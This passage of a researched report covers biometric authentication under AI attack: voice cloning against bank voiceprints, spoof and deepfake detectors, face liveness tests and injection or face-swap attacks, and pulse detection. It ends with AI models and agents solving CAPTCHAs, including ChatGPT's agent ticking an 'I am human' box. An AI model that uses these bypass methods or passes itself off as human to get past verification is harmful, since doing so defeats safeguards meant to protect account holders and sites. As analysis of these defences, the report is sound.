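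By 2013 about 30,000 Barclays clients had signed up for a voice check, according to Fortune's *Meet your new password your voice* (2013). The check took 40 to 60 seconds and let them hear a balance but not move money. The US broker Charles Schwab promised "No more PINs" in *Schwab voice ID Service* (2014), though it added in the small print that riskier transactions might still need one. In 2016 HSBC and its sister bank First Direct began offering voice and fingerprint checks to more than 15 million retail customers in Britain, according to The Independent's *HSBC voice and fingerprint verification rolled out for mobile banking phone app*. Callers to both HSBC and Lloyds prove who they are by saying "my voice is my password".

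### How a voiceprint works

An HSBC customer enrols by saying the phrase up to five times. In a modern system, a neural network turns the recordings into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Developers train the network on many speakers, so that two recordings of one person give vectors pointing in nearly the same direction and recordings of different people do not. The bank stores the vector as the customer's voiceprint. On the next call the network makes a new vector, and the software compares the two, usually by cosine similarity:

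similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** is the stored vector and **b** is the new one. The top line multiplies each number in **a** by the matching number in **b** and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The caller passes if the result exceeds a threshold.

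Some systems don't need a set phrase. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sold call centres a system that needed 30 seconds of ordinary speech to enrol a caller and 10 seconds to recognise one later, according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. The US bank Chase creates the voiceprint while its staff handle the customer's call, and tells customers in *Security as unique as your voice* that they don't need to do anything.

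HSBC says in *Voice ID* that its software checks over 100 traits, including the size and shape of the caller's mouth. But the software only receives sound, so it will give a similar vector to any sound with the same traits, whether it comes from a mouth or a loudspeaker. A voice-cloning program uses recordings of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them. The closer the likeness, the higher the speech will tend to score, even if the program's makers never thought about banks.

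The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the bank's software either. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) compares cloning with a subtler attack that adds computed noise to a recording. The noise works well if the attacker has full access to the bank's model, which cloning doesn't require, but it often fails when someone plays the recording aloud. A voiceprint also can't distinguish a live caller from a recording, a weakness researchers demonstrated in the 1990s by playing recordings to early systems.

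### What HSBC says it saved

HSBC UK (2021) announced that Voice ID had prevented almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. Since launch, it had caught more than 43,000 fraudulent calls and protected £981 million. 2.8 million customers were using it.

These are HSBC's own figures, and it didn't explain how it calculated them. They work out at about £23,000 per call, which seems a lot for a fraudster to steal on an average call. HSBC may have counted the money in the accounts at risk instead of what it would otherwise have lost. The bank also reported a 50% fall in fraud, but in one place it called this attempted fraud and in another reported fraud. Voice ID could have caused either, but so could customers moving to the bank's app during the pandemic.

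Still, the check probably did stop a lot of people. A fraudster who has bought a stranger's security number and phones the bank in his own voice will nearly always fail it. HSBC also compared new callers with a library of known fraudsters' voiceprints, so it could recognise a man who tried forty accounts. Both uses depend on the fraudster speaking in his own voice. A clone sounds like the customer, so it can pass the first check and avoid a match with the library.

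### From a twin to a clone

The first well-known break of a bank's voiceprint check came in 2017, when the BBC reporter Dan Simmons enrolled in HSBC's Voice ID and his non-identical twin, Joe, got into the account by imitating him on the phone, without any software. HSBC said it would review ways to make the system more sensitive, according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*. A stricter threshold would have kept out more impostors but also rejected more real customers, such as those with colds.

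In 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice, got into his own Lloyds account with a clone of his voice made with ElevenLabs software (Biometric Update, *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*). A Guardian Australia reporter then repeated the experiment on the voice check used by the Australian Taxation Office and the benefits agency Centrelink. Four minutes of recorded speech were enough to fool it, even though the agency responsible for Centrelink said that its system tested for a live speaker (Biometric Update, *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*).

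The reporters knew their own account details, which a thief would first have to obtain. One success each is also weak evidence of how often such an attack works.

In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo attacked systems that combined a voiceprint with a detector of synthetic speech. Their program altered cloned speech to remove the traces that such detectors look for. It got past the weakest systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts. It succeeded less often against Amazon's call-centre product, getting through 10% of the time with a single four-second attempt and more than 40% of the time within 30 seconds.

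### Clones against a leading model

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested clones of many more people. The researchers trained three free cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers in a public collection. Each system then produced 20 minutes of fake speech per person. The researchers ran the fakes through a leading type of speaker-verification model, with its threshold set so that only 0.01% of ordinary impostors would pass, which is also NIST's limit.

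| Cloning system | How it works | Average similarity to the real speaker | Share of fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Turns text into speech | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| GPT-SoVITS | Turns text into speech | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| RVC | Changes one speaker's voice into another's | 0.558 | 43.1% |

The best clones passed more than 8,000 times as often as ordinary impostors. The average Bert-VITS2 clone scored about as high as a genuine recording of the customer, and two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

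The table also suggests why a stricter threshold wouldn't help. If the clones' scores form bell curves of equal width, the threshold was probably about 0.58. It would then have to be above 0.9 to let in only 1% of the Bert-VITS2 clones, and hardly any real customer would score that high.

Hong and colleagues describe the systems they broke as commercial, but they trained the model themselves on public recordings. A bank's own system might do better, particularly if it also has a detector. They stress how little speech an attacker needs and list GPT-SoVITS as usable with half a minute, but their bypass rates come from clones trained on 20 minutes. Many people have that much speech online, but most bank customers probably don't. Cost is less of an obstacle, since the researchers put the price of cloning one speaker with ElevenLabs, which they didn't test, at about 73 cents.

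### Detecting synthetic speech

Since a voiceprint check can't tell a good clone from the customer, defenders add a second program that looks for signs of synthesis. Researchers compare these detectors in a series of public contests called ASVspoof. The evaluation data for the fifth contest, ASVspoof 5, contains 16 kinds of attack that are missing from the official training data, including some designed to fool detectors. The organisers also compressed many of the recordings or sent them through real telephones.

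The best results come from a public leaderboard cited in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that makes detectors. Four commercial products on the leaderboard have equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79%. In 2024, the system that another company, Reality Defender, entered in the contest had an equal error rate of 5.5%.

Results for other detectors vary more. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a detector with an equal error rate of 0.03% on SpoofCeleb, an easier collection of fakes, and 3.60% on ASVspoof 5. The detector's rate for individual ASVspoof 5 attacks ranged from 0.48% to 7.74%. Heavy compression had less effect, raising the rate to at most 4.48%. An attacker who can choose a cloning program will face an error rate closer to the detector's worst than to its average.

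Hong and colleagues found a much larger drop. Their detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on fakes from the three cloning systems it had trained on and 24.84% on fakes from eight newer systems. The test on newer systems used only 326 clips, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower, but it would still be many times 0.83%. Background noise alone raised the rate to 16.24%, although training on noisy speech brought it down to 2.55%.

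One group reported 25% errors on unfamiliar attacks while commercial products make fewer than 1%, perhaps because "unfamiliar" means different things in the different tests. ASVspoof 5 withheld its 16 attacks from the official training data, but companies can train on whatever they like, including speech from the same or similar generators. Hong and colleagues chose recent systems that their detector hadn't been trained on, most of them not open to the public. A bank needs to know how well a detector will work on next month's cloning software, and a fixed collection of fakes becomes a worse test of that as it ages.

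Even an error rate of 0.38% would affect many callers at a large bank. HSBC UK's phone system was taking more than 450,000 calls a week in 2021, so a detector with that error rate would wrongly flag about 1,700 of them a week. HSBC had been catching roughly 165 fraudulent calls a week since 2016. Even if all of those had used cloned voices, about ten in eleven alarms would be false.

### Random phrases, longer listening and call-backs

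The phrase that HSBC and Lloyds customers say is publicly known, so an attacker can prepare it in advance. Lloyds promises in *Voice ID* never to ring customers and ask them to repeat it. Asking for a random phrase instead would defeat an old recording, but it would be much less effective against a program that turns any text into speech, or one that changes the attacker's voice as he talks.

A bank can also keep listening after the caller has passed. This makes a fraudster keep up the pretence for a whole conversation, which was hard when he had to prepare each sentence. It has become easier: *VoxENES 2026* (2026), a benchmark that tests detectors on newer voice generators, cites a 2026 model that clones a voice and converses in real time. Repeated checks also give an honest caller more chances to fail. If a detector wrongly flags 0.38% of ten-second clips and its errors are independent,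 it will flag 11% of honest customers at some point in a five-minute call. (In practice the same callers would tend to fail repeatedly, so the share would be lower.)

The remaining responses add a check on something other than the voice. FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever* reports Santander's announcement that it would recognise customers by the number they call from and a spoken phrase, instead of numbers they keyed in. But a phone number isn't secret, and callers can fake the one that appears. The consultant Matt Smallman told Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, that phone companies could help greatly by sharing what they know about the caller's device, and called their failure to do so the "real missed opportunity".

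Calling the customer back on a registered number, or asking them to confirm in the bank's app, is stronger because the attacker then also needs the customer's phone. Call-backs rely on the telephone network, and NIST restricts its use for confirming identity by requiring organisations to tell users about the risks and offer an alternative. An app avoids the network's weaknesses, but a fraudster can call the customer, pose as the bank and talk them into pressing "approve".

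### Whether a beaten layer is worth keeping

In July 2025 OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called it "crazy" that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints and said AI had "fully defeated" them. Senapati quotes the remark in *From Voice to Device Biometrics*, on the blog of a company that sells banks an alternative. OpenAI also had an interest in the matter. In 2024 it had advised businesses to phase out voice authentication before it released its own voice-cloning tool, which it still hadn't released by August 2025.

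Vendors answer that voice remains useful as one layer among several. How much it adds depends on whether the fraudster uses a cloned voice. Suppose a bank requires both a voice match and a confirmation in its app, and the two fail independently. The voice check would stop 99.99% of the attacks that got past the app if the fraudsters used their own voices, but only 17% if they used the best clones in Hong and colleagues' test. "Fully defeated" is therefore too strong, because the check still stops almost everyone who doesn't use a clone. This advantage shrinks as cloning gets easier.

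The argument also assumes that the layers exist. HSBC tells customers that once they have entered an account or card number, they "just need" their voice to get into telephone banking. Most people don't guard an account number as they would a password, so an attacker with a cloned voice might need little else. If the line is too noisy for Voice ID, an agent asks security questions instead, so an attacker can choose whichever check is easier to beat.

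Mitchell makes a better case for voice by comparing it with those questions. In Mitchell's view, the greatest danger from synthetic speech is a scammer who poses as a bank employee and gets a customer to reveal passwords or authorise a payment. The customer can read out a security number to such a caller, but not a voiceprint. But the caller could record the conversation and use it to clone the customer's voice.

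The best-known losses also involve deceived people. Kamel and colleagues cite three: €220,000 from a British energy company in 2019, about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates in 2020, and $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in 2024. The energy executive and the Arup employee believed they were dealing with their bosses, and the fraudsters in the Emirates impersonated a company director. None of the three descriptions includes a voiceprint check, though Kamel and colleagues treat the cases as evidence that weaknesses in voice authentication now cause large-scale fraud. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), however, criminals have used cloned voices to get into accounts, so the threat to automated checks isn't only hypothetical.

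The same caution applies to the Italian bank Fideuram. In October, *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reported that fraudsters had stolen €95 million from it. The words "messaging fraud" and "AI impersonation" suggest that the thieves deceived people, but they don't show whether an automated check also failed. Until that is clear, the case shouldn't count as a failure of voiceprints.

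### Suppliers leave and banks stay

The clearest withdrawals have come from companies that supplied the technology. AWS stopped accepting new customers for its voice check in May 2025 and ended support on 20 May 2026. Google removed its equivalent, Speaker ID, from its website in July 2025. Microsoft had 80% to 90% of the market when it bought the voice company Nuance in 2022, but by 2025 Smallman thought its product was fading. Resemble AI, a competitor, states in *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper* that Microsoft has since set end dates for support, the last in June 2026.

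Cloning was only part of the reason. Mitchell describes voice checks as a marginal business for all three companies, and Smallman said that Amazon and Google had never offered what the largest banks needed. As synthetic speech became harder to detect, the risk to their reputations grew, which made leaving easier. Another consultant, Simon Marchand, said in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* that Amazon "didn't know what it was doing". Amazon referred its customers to Pindrop, a specialist in voice checks, and let them take their callers' biometric data with them, so a caller who had enrolled with one supplier could end up on file with another.

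Institutions that adopted voice checks have mostly kept them. Lloyds was still inviting customers to enrol in November 2026. In July, HSBC was offering Voice ID on its site for the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man, including to UK customers, and telling customers that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice". Chase still offered its version in June. The US investment company Fidelity was telling customers in July that a voice print "cannot be duplicated". Both Australian agencies in the Guardian's test were still enrolling people in 2026, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint* and the ATO's *Privacy notice voice biometrics*.

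HSBC's claim has been out of date for at least three years, and the bank partly concedes this elsewhere on the same site. It advises customers who speak through a synthesiser not to enrol, partly because some synthesisers share a voice, which makes them a security risk.

By contrast, NIST's 2025 guidelines for US federal agencies state that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used", with no exception for systems that have a detector. Private companies can choose whether to follow the guidelines, so American banks and brokers can keep using voiceprints, as can HSBC and the Australian tax office.

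Voice therefore doesn't fit the pattern of escalation very well. Banks adopted voiceprints for reasons other than AI getting past their security questions, and many still use voiceprints even though AI can now imitate a customer's voice. Banks that add a phone or an app are escalating, but those that drop voice can fall back on the security numbers and questions they never got rid of. The numbers and answers are less intimate than a voiceprint but easier to steal. NIST's ban on voice doesn't cover face recognition, which agencies may still use if the customer also has a physical device and the system checks that the camera isn't looking at a copy.

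## 2017 to 2026: face scans, liveness tests and deepfakes

A bank can compare a new customer's face with the photograph in a passport or other identity document, but it has no earlier recording to compare with their voice. Remote face checks have spread in large part because they let people open accounts and apply for government services without visiting an office.

In a typical check, the customer photographs an identity document, and software judges whether the document is genuine. The customer then takes a selfie, which a face-recognition program compares with the photograph on the document. Finally, a liveness test checks that the selfie came from a person in front of the camera at that moment, not from a copy.

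A thief with a stolen driving licence needs a copy of its owner's face that can pass the liveness test. A forged licence is easier to use because the thief can put his own photograph on it. A live selfie of his own face then passes both the face match and the liveness test.

Forged documents get less attention than deepfakes, but software often misses them, and even a perfect liveness test can't stop them. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven products for checking documents in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, and five accepted too many false ones. According to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, Incode's product accepted 13.79% of false documents and rejected only 0.6% of genuine ones, while Microblink's accepted 0.88% of false documents and rejected 3.15% of genuine ones. Products that matched selfies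 to documents did better. Ten of 16 met all of the department's minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

### What each liveness test assumes

Without a liveness test, a printed photograph held up to the phone could fool the face match. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of liveness test in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. An active test asks the user to do something, such as blink, while a passive one only analyses the picture or video. Each relies on something its designers thought a fake couldn't reproduce.

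| Test | What the software looks for | What a fake supposedly can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking, turning the head or reading out digits | The movement or speech it asked for | Respond to a request that nobody could predict |
| Passive analysis of texture and depth | Paper grain, glare from a screen, a face that is too flat | Reach the camera without showing signs of copying |
| Coloured light | Colours from the phone's screen reflected in the skin | Reflect the right colours at the right moment |
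| Pulse | Slight changes in skin colour with each heartbeat | Reproduce the blood flow of a living person |

A request to blink stops a printed photograph but not a video of the victim blinking. Asking for a random series of movements makes a matching video harder to find. Coloured light from the screen works similarly, because an attacker who recorded a video in advance could not have known which colours would appear. According to *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), services use these tests because the attacker is in a private place and can easily try again and again.

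Passive tests require nothing extra from the user, which appeals to banks that don't want customers to give up halfway. They also depend more than the other three tests on how the attacker made the copy, because much of passive analysis looks for paper, screens and masks, while the others look for something a real face does.

### When the picture doesn't come from the camera

In a presentation attack, a real camera films a copy of a face, while in an injection attack, the attacker feeds synthetic video into the software in place of the camera's recording. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a NIST study (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), calls injection a particular concern on personal devices, where it is hard to tell a virtual camera from a physical one.

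Injection removes much of the evidence that passive tests rely on. A filmed printout has paper grain, and a filmed tablet may show glare or an edge. Injected video has none of these, because nobody held a copy up to a camera. It may contain flaws left by the deepfake software, but those vary between programs, and a detector trained on printouts and masks hasn't learned to find them.

Active tests are vulnerable to face swaps, in which software replaces the face of a living person, called the driver, with the victim's face. DeepFaceLive, an open-source program that Seibold, Eisert and colleagues (2025) used for *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, can do this in real time. If the bank's app asks the customer to turn left, the driver turns left, and the video shows the victim's face turning. Tests that use coloured light are harder for the software, which also has to get the reflections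 right.

The bank therefore has to check both that the video shows a real face and that it came from a real camera. It can't do this from the video alone, because a perfect fake would be identical to a genuine recording. Some services look for signs of virtual-camera software, and others require device attestation from the phone.

### One photograph against six suppliers

In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested deepfakes against face checks from six commercial suppliers, most of them market leaders in China. Many apps relied on these suppliers, so a weakness in one supplier's check could affect every app that used it. The researchers used only one photograph of each victim. They sent the fakes directly to the suppliers' services, as an attacker who had already bypassed the camera would, so their results are better evidence about injection attacks than about masks or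 printouts.

Five of the suppliers offered a passive check of a short video. The best fakes passed more than 40% of the time at all five, and more than 90% of the time at one. To pass, a fake had to get through the liveness test, the face match and, at the minority of suppliers that had one, a separate deepfake detector.

Some suppliers asked the user to read out random digits but checked the speech separately from the face, so a synthetic voice could read the digits while the face in the video mouthed something else. One supplier claimed to compare the lips with the sound, yet it accepted videos in which the lips didn't move at all. Another supplier did compare them and rejected every fake with the wrong lip movements. The researchers then made fakes with matching lip movements and found that this check was still at high risk. Using longer strings of digits didn't make the checks any safer.

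Asking for random head movements didn't help much either. At one supplier, fakes passed the liveness test up to 97% of the time and the whole check up to 80%. None of the suppliers checked whether one frame followed naturally from the last, so the researchers could join separate clips of the requested movements.

One supplier's deepfake detector accepted only 37% of genuine videos but about 60% of those made with the best face-swap program. The genuine videos came from a research collection, and customers following an app's instructions would probably have passed more often. Even so, if fakes score higher than real people, no threshold will make the detector accept real people and reject fakes. The detector was probably responding to something other than forgery, such as lighting or video quality.

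Criminals were already attacking such checks. Li and colleagues cite a group that used open-source deepfake tools to get past a government face check and issue false tax invoices valued at $76.2 million. The group deceived an automated check rather than an employee, as the best-known voice frauds did. The suppliers confirmed the researchers' findings, and one announced that it had joined a deepfake detection project. Both the fakes and the defences have changed since then, so the success rates describe the services as they were at the time.

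### Masks, printouts and dim rooms

In early 2023 NIST tested 82 passive detectors from 45 developers on about 20,000 presentation attacks and 21,000 genuine images. It left out active tests, special hardware and injection attacks. The table shows the best result for each of six impersonation methods at two settings, first where the detector rejects 1% of honest users and then where it misses 1% of attacks.

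| Attack | Attacks missed, if 1% of honest users fail | Honest users rejected, if 1% of attacks may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Printed photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 13% | 20% |

Different programs performed best against different attacks, so no single product did as well as the table suggests. An attacker can also choose whichever attack a bank's product handles worst. Even the best program missed 13% of the hardest attack to detect, nearly twice the 7% maximum that NIST now recommends. NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect and kept the others secret, partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to them.

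The visible edge of the photo or tablet, and the hands holding it, helped the programs detect the easiest attack. When NIST zoomed in to leave these out of the frame, all the programs made more errors, some many more. Combining the scores of four good programs worked better than the best single program on every type of impersonation. This supports combining signals, although the bank would have to pay for four products.

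Howard and colleagues studied the other kind of error, the rejection of honest users. In September 2024 their laboratory, working with the Department of Homeland Security, photographed 634 paid volunteers with an iPhone, a Google Pixel and a Samsung Galaxy. It ran the pictures through nine commercial passive detectors, which the suppliers had set to reject about 1% of honest users. In office lighting, with a staff member guiding each volunteer, seven of the nine rejected fewer than 3% of volunteers on every phone. When volunteers took their own selfies following on-screen instructions, as bank customers do, only four did, and in a dim room only one did.

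The choice of phone mattered a lot for some products. In dim light, one detector rejected 66% of people photographed with the iPhone but 4% of the same group photographed with the Samsung. The researchers estimate that a typical detector that rejects 1.4% of people in the office would reject 2.8% when they take their own selfies and 5.4% in dim light. The study tested only real people, so it didn't measure how many fakes the detectors would have caught, and a detector that accepted everyone would have had a perfect score.

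The 2025 rally measured both kinds of error for six active and 12 passive systems. All but one of the passive systems missed the minimum standard for catching attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. An active system from Identy.io did best at catching attacks, letting none through. It rejected 6% of honest users, just over the 5% limit, and took about 18 seconds. It met three of the department's four performance goals, and no other system met more than one.

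The active systems may have outperformed the passive ones partly because they were tested differently. According to Identy.io's *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the passive systems analysed samples that the laboratory had already collected, while the active ones dealt with real users. Stopping every attack in a test also doesn't prove that a system would stop every future attack, since one that lets through 1% of attacks has about a one in twenty chance of stopping 300 in a row.

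Errors also add up across the steps of a check. If a bank combined Microblink's document check with Identy.io's liveness test, and their errors were independent, about 9% of honest customers would fail at least one of them on the first attempt. That figure doesn't include errors in comparing customers' faces with their documents.

### Attack counts from companies that sell defences

Companies that sell face checks often publish much more dramatic figures. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) repeats a claim by one of them, Sumsub, that the number of deepfakes detected worldwide rose about tenfold from 2022 to 2023. As Xavier acknowledges, the rise partly reflects better detection. If a vendor doubles its customers and goes from catching 20% of deepfakes to catching 80%, its count rises eightfold even if each customer faces as many attacks as before.

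A forecast is even weaker evidence. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that promotes new ways of logging in, predicts that deepfake fraud will rise by 495% in 2026, but gives no source.

Surveys of banks avoid some of these problems. In 2025 a third of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies told American Banker that their organisation had experienced deepfake attacks and changed its processes as a result (*Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*). That suggests the attacks are common. But an executive might count a phone call to an employee in a cloned voice as a deepfake attack, so the survey can't show how often fakes get past a liveness test. The laboratory tests can't either, because they measure how well the fakes work and not how many criminals use them.

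### The fakes that had a heartbeat

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the face. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the skin changes colour slightly with every beat. People can't see the change, but software can measure it in ordinary video by averaging the skin's colour in each frame and looking for a regular rhythm.

Several research groups used the pulse signal in videos of faces to detect deepfakes. Deepfake programs had been trained to make faces look right but not to preserve a pulse, so the researchers expected it to disappear. FakeCatcher, a detector from 2020, measured the signal in three parts of the face, turned the measurements into a kind of image, and used a neural network to classify the video as real or fake. Such detectors did well in tests, and several studies concluded that deepfakes had no detectable heartbeat.

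Early signs suggested that this explanation was incomplete. FakeCatcher separated real videos from fakes better when it used rhythms of up to 900 beats a minute, far faster than a human heart can beat, so it was presumably picking up some other flaw in the fakes. Much of the research also used compressed, low-quality videos, in which even a real person's pulse is hard to measure.

Seibold and colleagues tested the assumption with better videos. They filmed 12 people in a studio and recorded the heartbeats of some of them with medical sensors. They made 858 deepfakes by swapping faces between pairs of people, and 32 more with DeepFaceLive. To measure the pulse, their software tracked the face from frame to frame so that movement wouldn't affect the result. It kept only rhythms between 42 and 180 beats a minute and subtracted any flicker that also appeared in the background.

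The software found a pulse in all of the study's own deepfakes. In the genuine videos, its estimate differed from the sensor reading by an average of 1.80 beats a minute. For the fakes, the researchers compared the estimate with the pulse of the driver, the person whose movements the fake copied. The average difference was 1.85 beats a minute for their own face swaps and 3.24 for those made with DeepFaceLive. The face-swapping software had replaced the driver's face but kept enough of the slight colour changes in the original video for the driver's pulse to remain detectable.

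The pulse was weaker in the fakes than in the originals, and it matched the driver's pulse strongly for DeepFaceLive but only moderately for the other method. Studio lighting and a high-resolution camera also made the pulse easier to measure than it would be in a selfie. The results were much less consistent in an older public collection of fakes. Even so, a detector that only checks for a heartbeat will now accept many good fakes.

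Checking for a pulse may remain useful in liveness tests against presentation attacks such as silicone masks, which have no pulse of their own. An injected face swap, however, can have a pulse because a living person is driving it. Pulse checks also take honest users longer than blinking. Seibold and colleagues needed at least ten seconds of video, and cutting this to five roughly tripled the errors in the estimated pulse.

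One proposed check measures how blood flows through different parts of the face, instead of measuring one pulse for the whole face. The pattern depends on a person's blood vessels, and current face swaps may not reproduce it convincingly. In a preliminary test, a detector based on this idea had an 87.4% chance of giving a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine video. If the scores for fake and genuine videos form bell curves of equal width, a service that let in only 1% of such fakes would have to reject about three quarters of its honest users. The detector would need to improve a great deal before a bank could rely on it alone.

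This method might not stay useful for long either. In *Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote that "the AI models will start mimicking that". Seibold and colleagues expect attackers to try, and plan to train their detector on more convincing fakes. Blinking had lost its value as a sign before the pulse did. In 2018 researchers could identify some deepfakes because the faces didn't blink, as the programs had learned from photographs of people with their eyes open. Peter Eisert, who co-wrote the study with Seibold, described failure after two years as "the fate of all deepfake detectors", according to BBC Science Focus' *Deepfakes have heartbeats*.

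However, deepfakes could beat the pulse test without anyone having to target it. Developers of deepfake software wanted more realistic faces, and the faces they produced also showed a heartbeat.

### Standards for testing and a rule for banks

The main international standard for liveness tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, sets out how to test a product against presentation attacks and report its errors, but it sets no maximum error rate. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) mentions a system whose makers tested it under the standard with 150 fakes and 50 genuine samples from six people. Even if a system made no mistakes in a test that small, it might still let in about 2% of similar fakes and reject about 6% of honest users. Testing a product to the standard therefore doesn't guarantee a precise measure of how well it works.

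The standard also covers only what an attacker shows to the camera. In 2024 the European standards body CEN published a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099, for testing defences against injection. In its 2025 *Digital Identity Guidelines*, NIST tells services that check identities remotely to guard against injected and forged media, as well as photographs and masks. Both documents came some years after researchers showed why it matters whether the camera is real.

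On 1 July 2026, Mexico changed its banking rules to add facial biometrics for face-to-face transactions. The banking regulator had previously provided only for fingerprints, according to Basham's *Resolution amending the General provisions applicable to credit institutions* (2026). A customer's face must match the records of the electoral institute, the foreign ministry, the tax authority or another official body by at least 90%. Banks had until about early November to comply, based on the 90 working days reported in the Suprema Corte's *Síntesis del Diario Oficial de la Federación* (2026).

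Sources differ on how much choice banks have. Basham, a law firm, reads the rule as requiring them to introduce face recognition. Facephi's *Facial Biometrics in Mexican Banking* (2026), from a company that sells such systems, describes the rule as authorising them to use it. According to Facephi, the rule covers riskier transactions on accounts with high deposit limits or no limit. It also requires banks to encrypt the data and forbids them to sell it or share it with other institutions.

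How strict the 90% figure is depends on the software. In Hong and colleagues' voice tests, a minimum of 0.9 would have rejected nearly everyone, while another program might score many pairs of strangers at 0.9. A limit on false acceptances, such as NIST's, is easier to compare between products. Facephi's list of technical requirements also includes a liveness test that complies with ISO/IEC 30107-3, but no test for injection.

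Mexico's rule applies to customers standing in a bank, where an employee can see a mask and the bank controls the camera. Deepfakes are a much bigger problem when people open accounts from home. The FIDO Alliance nonetheless presents the rule as part of a response to AI-powered fraud. Basham gives a more general reason, that a second biometric makes the check more certain and secure. The rule requires more intimate evidence, but there is little sign that fakes had beaten the fingerprint check it adds to.

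### Faces as proof of age

Some face scans were introduced to comply with laws rather than to stop attackers. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites, and some other services that carry material harmful to children, to check their users' ages. Many let users take a selfie, from which software estimates their age. NIST had already published a test of age-estimation software in 2014, and it reported on newer programs in May 2024.

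An age check doesn't have to identify the visitor, so it can be less intrusive than matching a face to a passport. But age estimates are uncertain, which mostly affects young adults. Suppose the software's errors form a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. To let in only 1% of 17-year-olds, a site would have to require an estimated age of 24. It would then turn away about 98% of 18-year-olds and half of 24-year-olds. They would have to prove their age another way, often with an identity document, and thieves can steal copies of those documents from the company that stores them.

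In July 2025, some users in Britain quickly got past the selfie age check on the chat service Discord without using AI. They pointed the camera at a character in the video game *Death Stranding*, whose facial expressions they could control. This was a presentation attack using a screen, which NIST had found the best detectors could catch easily when the screen's edges were visible, but less easily when they weren't.

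These attackers also differ from the ones banks face. A bank's customer wants the check to keep impostors out, while a 15-year-old wants an age check to fail and isn't using a stolen account that could expose him. He can also ask an older brother to look into the camera. A liveness test won't stop this human relay, because the brother is a real adult and is physically present.

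## 2024 to 2026: general AI agents solve the puzzles

Most websites never check a visitor's face, and in 2024 many still relied on puzzles. Programs could already solve many of these puzzles, but each program handled only the kind its makers had designed it for. Plesner and colleagues' program, for instance, could recognize 13 kinds of object but could not solve a puzzle that involved rotating a shape.

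That limit had long helped websites, which could change a puzzle before a solver for it had paid for itself. Vision-language models weaken this advantage because their developers train them on a vast range of material instead of one kind of CAPTCHA. They take in pictures and text together and reply in text, so an attacker can show one an unfamiliar puzzle with the page's instructions and often get a usable answer without writing a new program. An AI agent is a model that can also act on its answer, because it operates a browser or computer by itself to carry out a task.

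### One program for 26 kinds of puzzle

Teoh and colleagues presented one such solver, Halligan, at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and treats each puzzle as a search through possible actions, according to *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026). Halligan solved 60.7% of puzzles from 26 families without training for any of them, and typically took about 22 seconds. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 70.6% of 3,000 tasks in a field test. Halligan was better at choosing between fixed options than at making continuous movements or solving three-dimensional puzzles.

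Halligan cost about $24 per thousand solutions, while the most expensive human service that Motoyama and colleagues tested in 2010 charged $20. An attacker who only wanted cheap solutions had little reason to stop hiring people. Defenders had more reason to worry. In 2003 von Ahn and colleagues had suggested replacing a broken puzzle with one based on a different unsolved problem, but a new puzzle no longer forces the attacker to start over.

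In July 2025 ChatGPT's agent, which carries out tasks in a browser for OpenAI's customers, ticked a box to confirm that it was human, and the website let it through. The agent passed for an ordinary visitor without solving a puzzle, and it was working for a customer rather than an attacker.

### Which puzzles models still failed

Wang and colleagues tested seven models on 378 puzzles of 18 types. Each model received the picture and instructions and gave an answer, such as a number or a point on the image. GPT-5 did best, solving 60.7% on the first try (the match with Halligan's figure is a coincidence). The models did well at picking out animals and following a path to a destination. They averaged less than 20% on six types, including adding up dice, clicking icons in order and placing a dot at the end of a drawn route.

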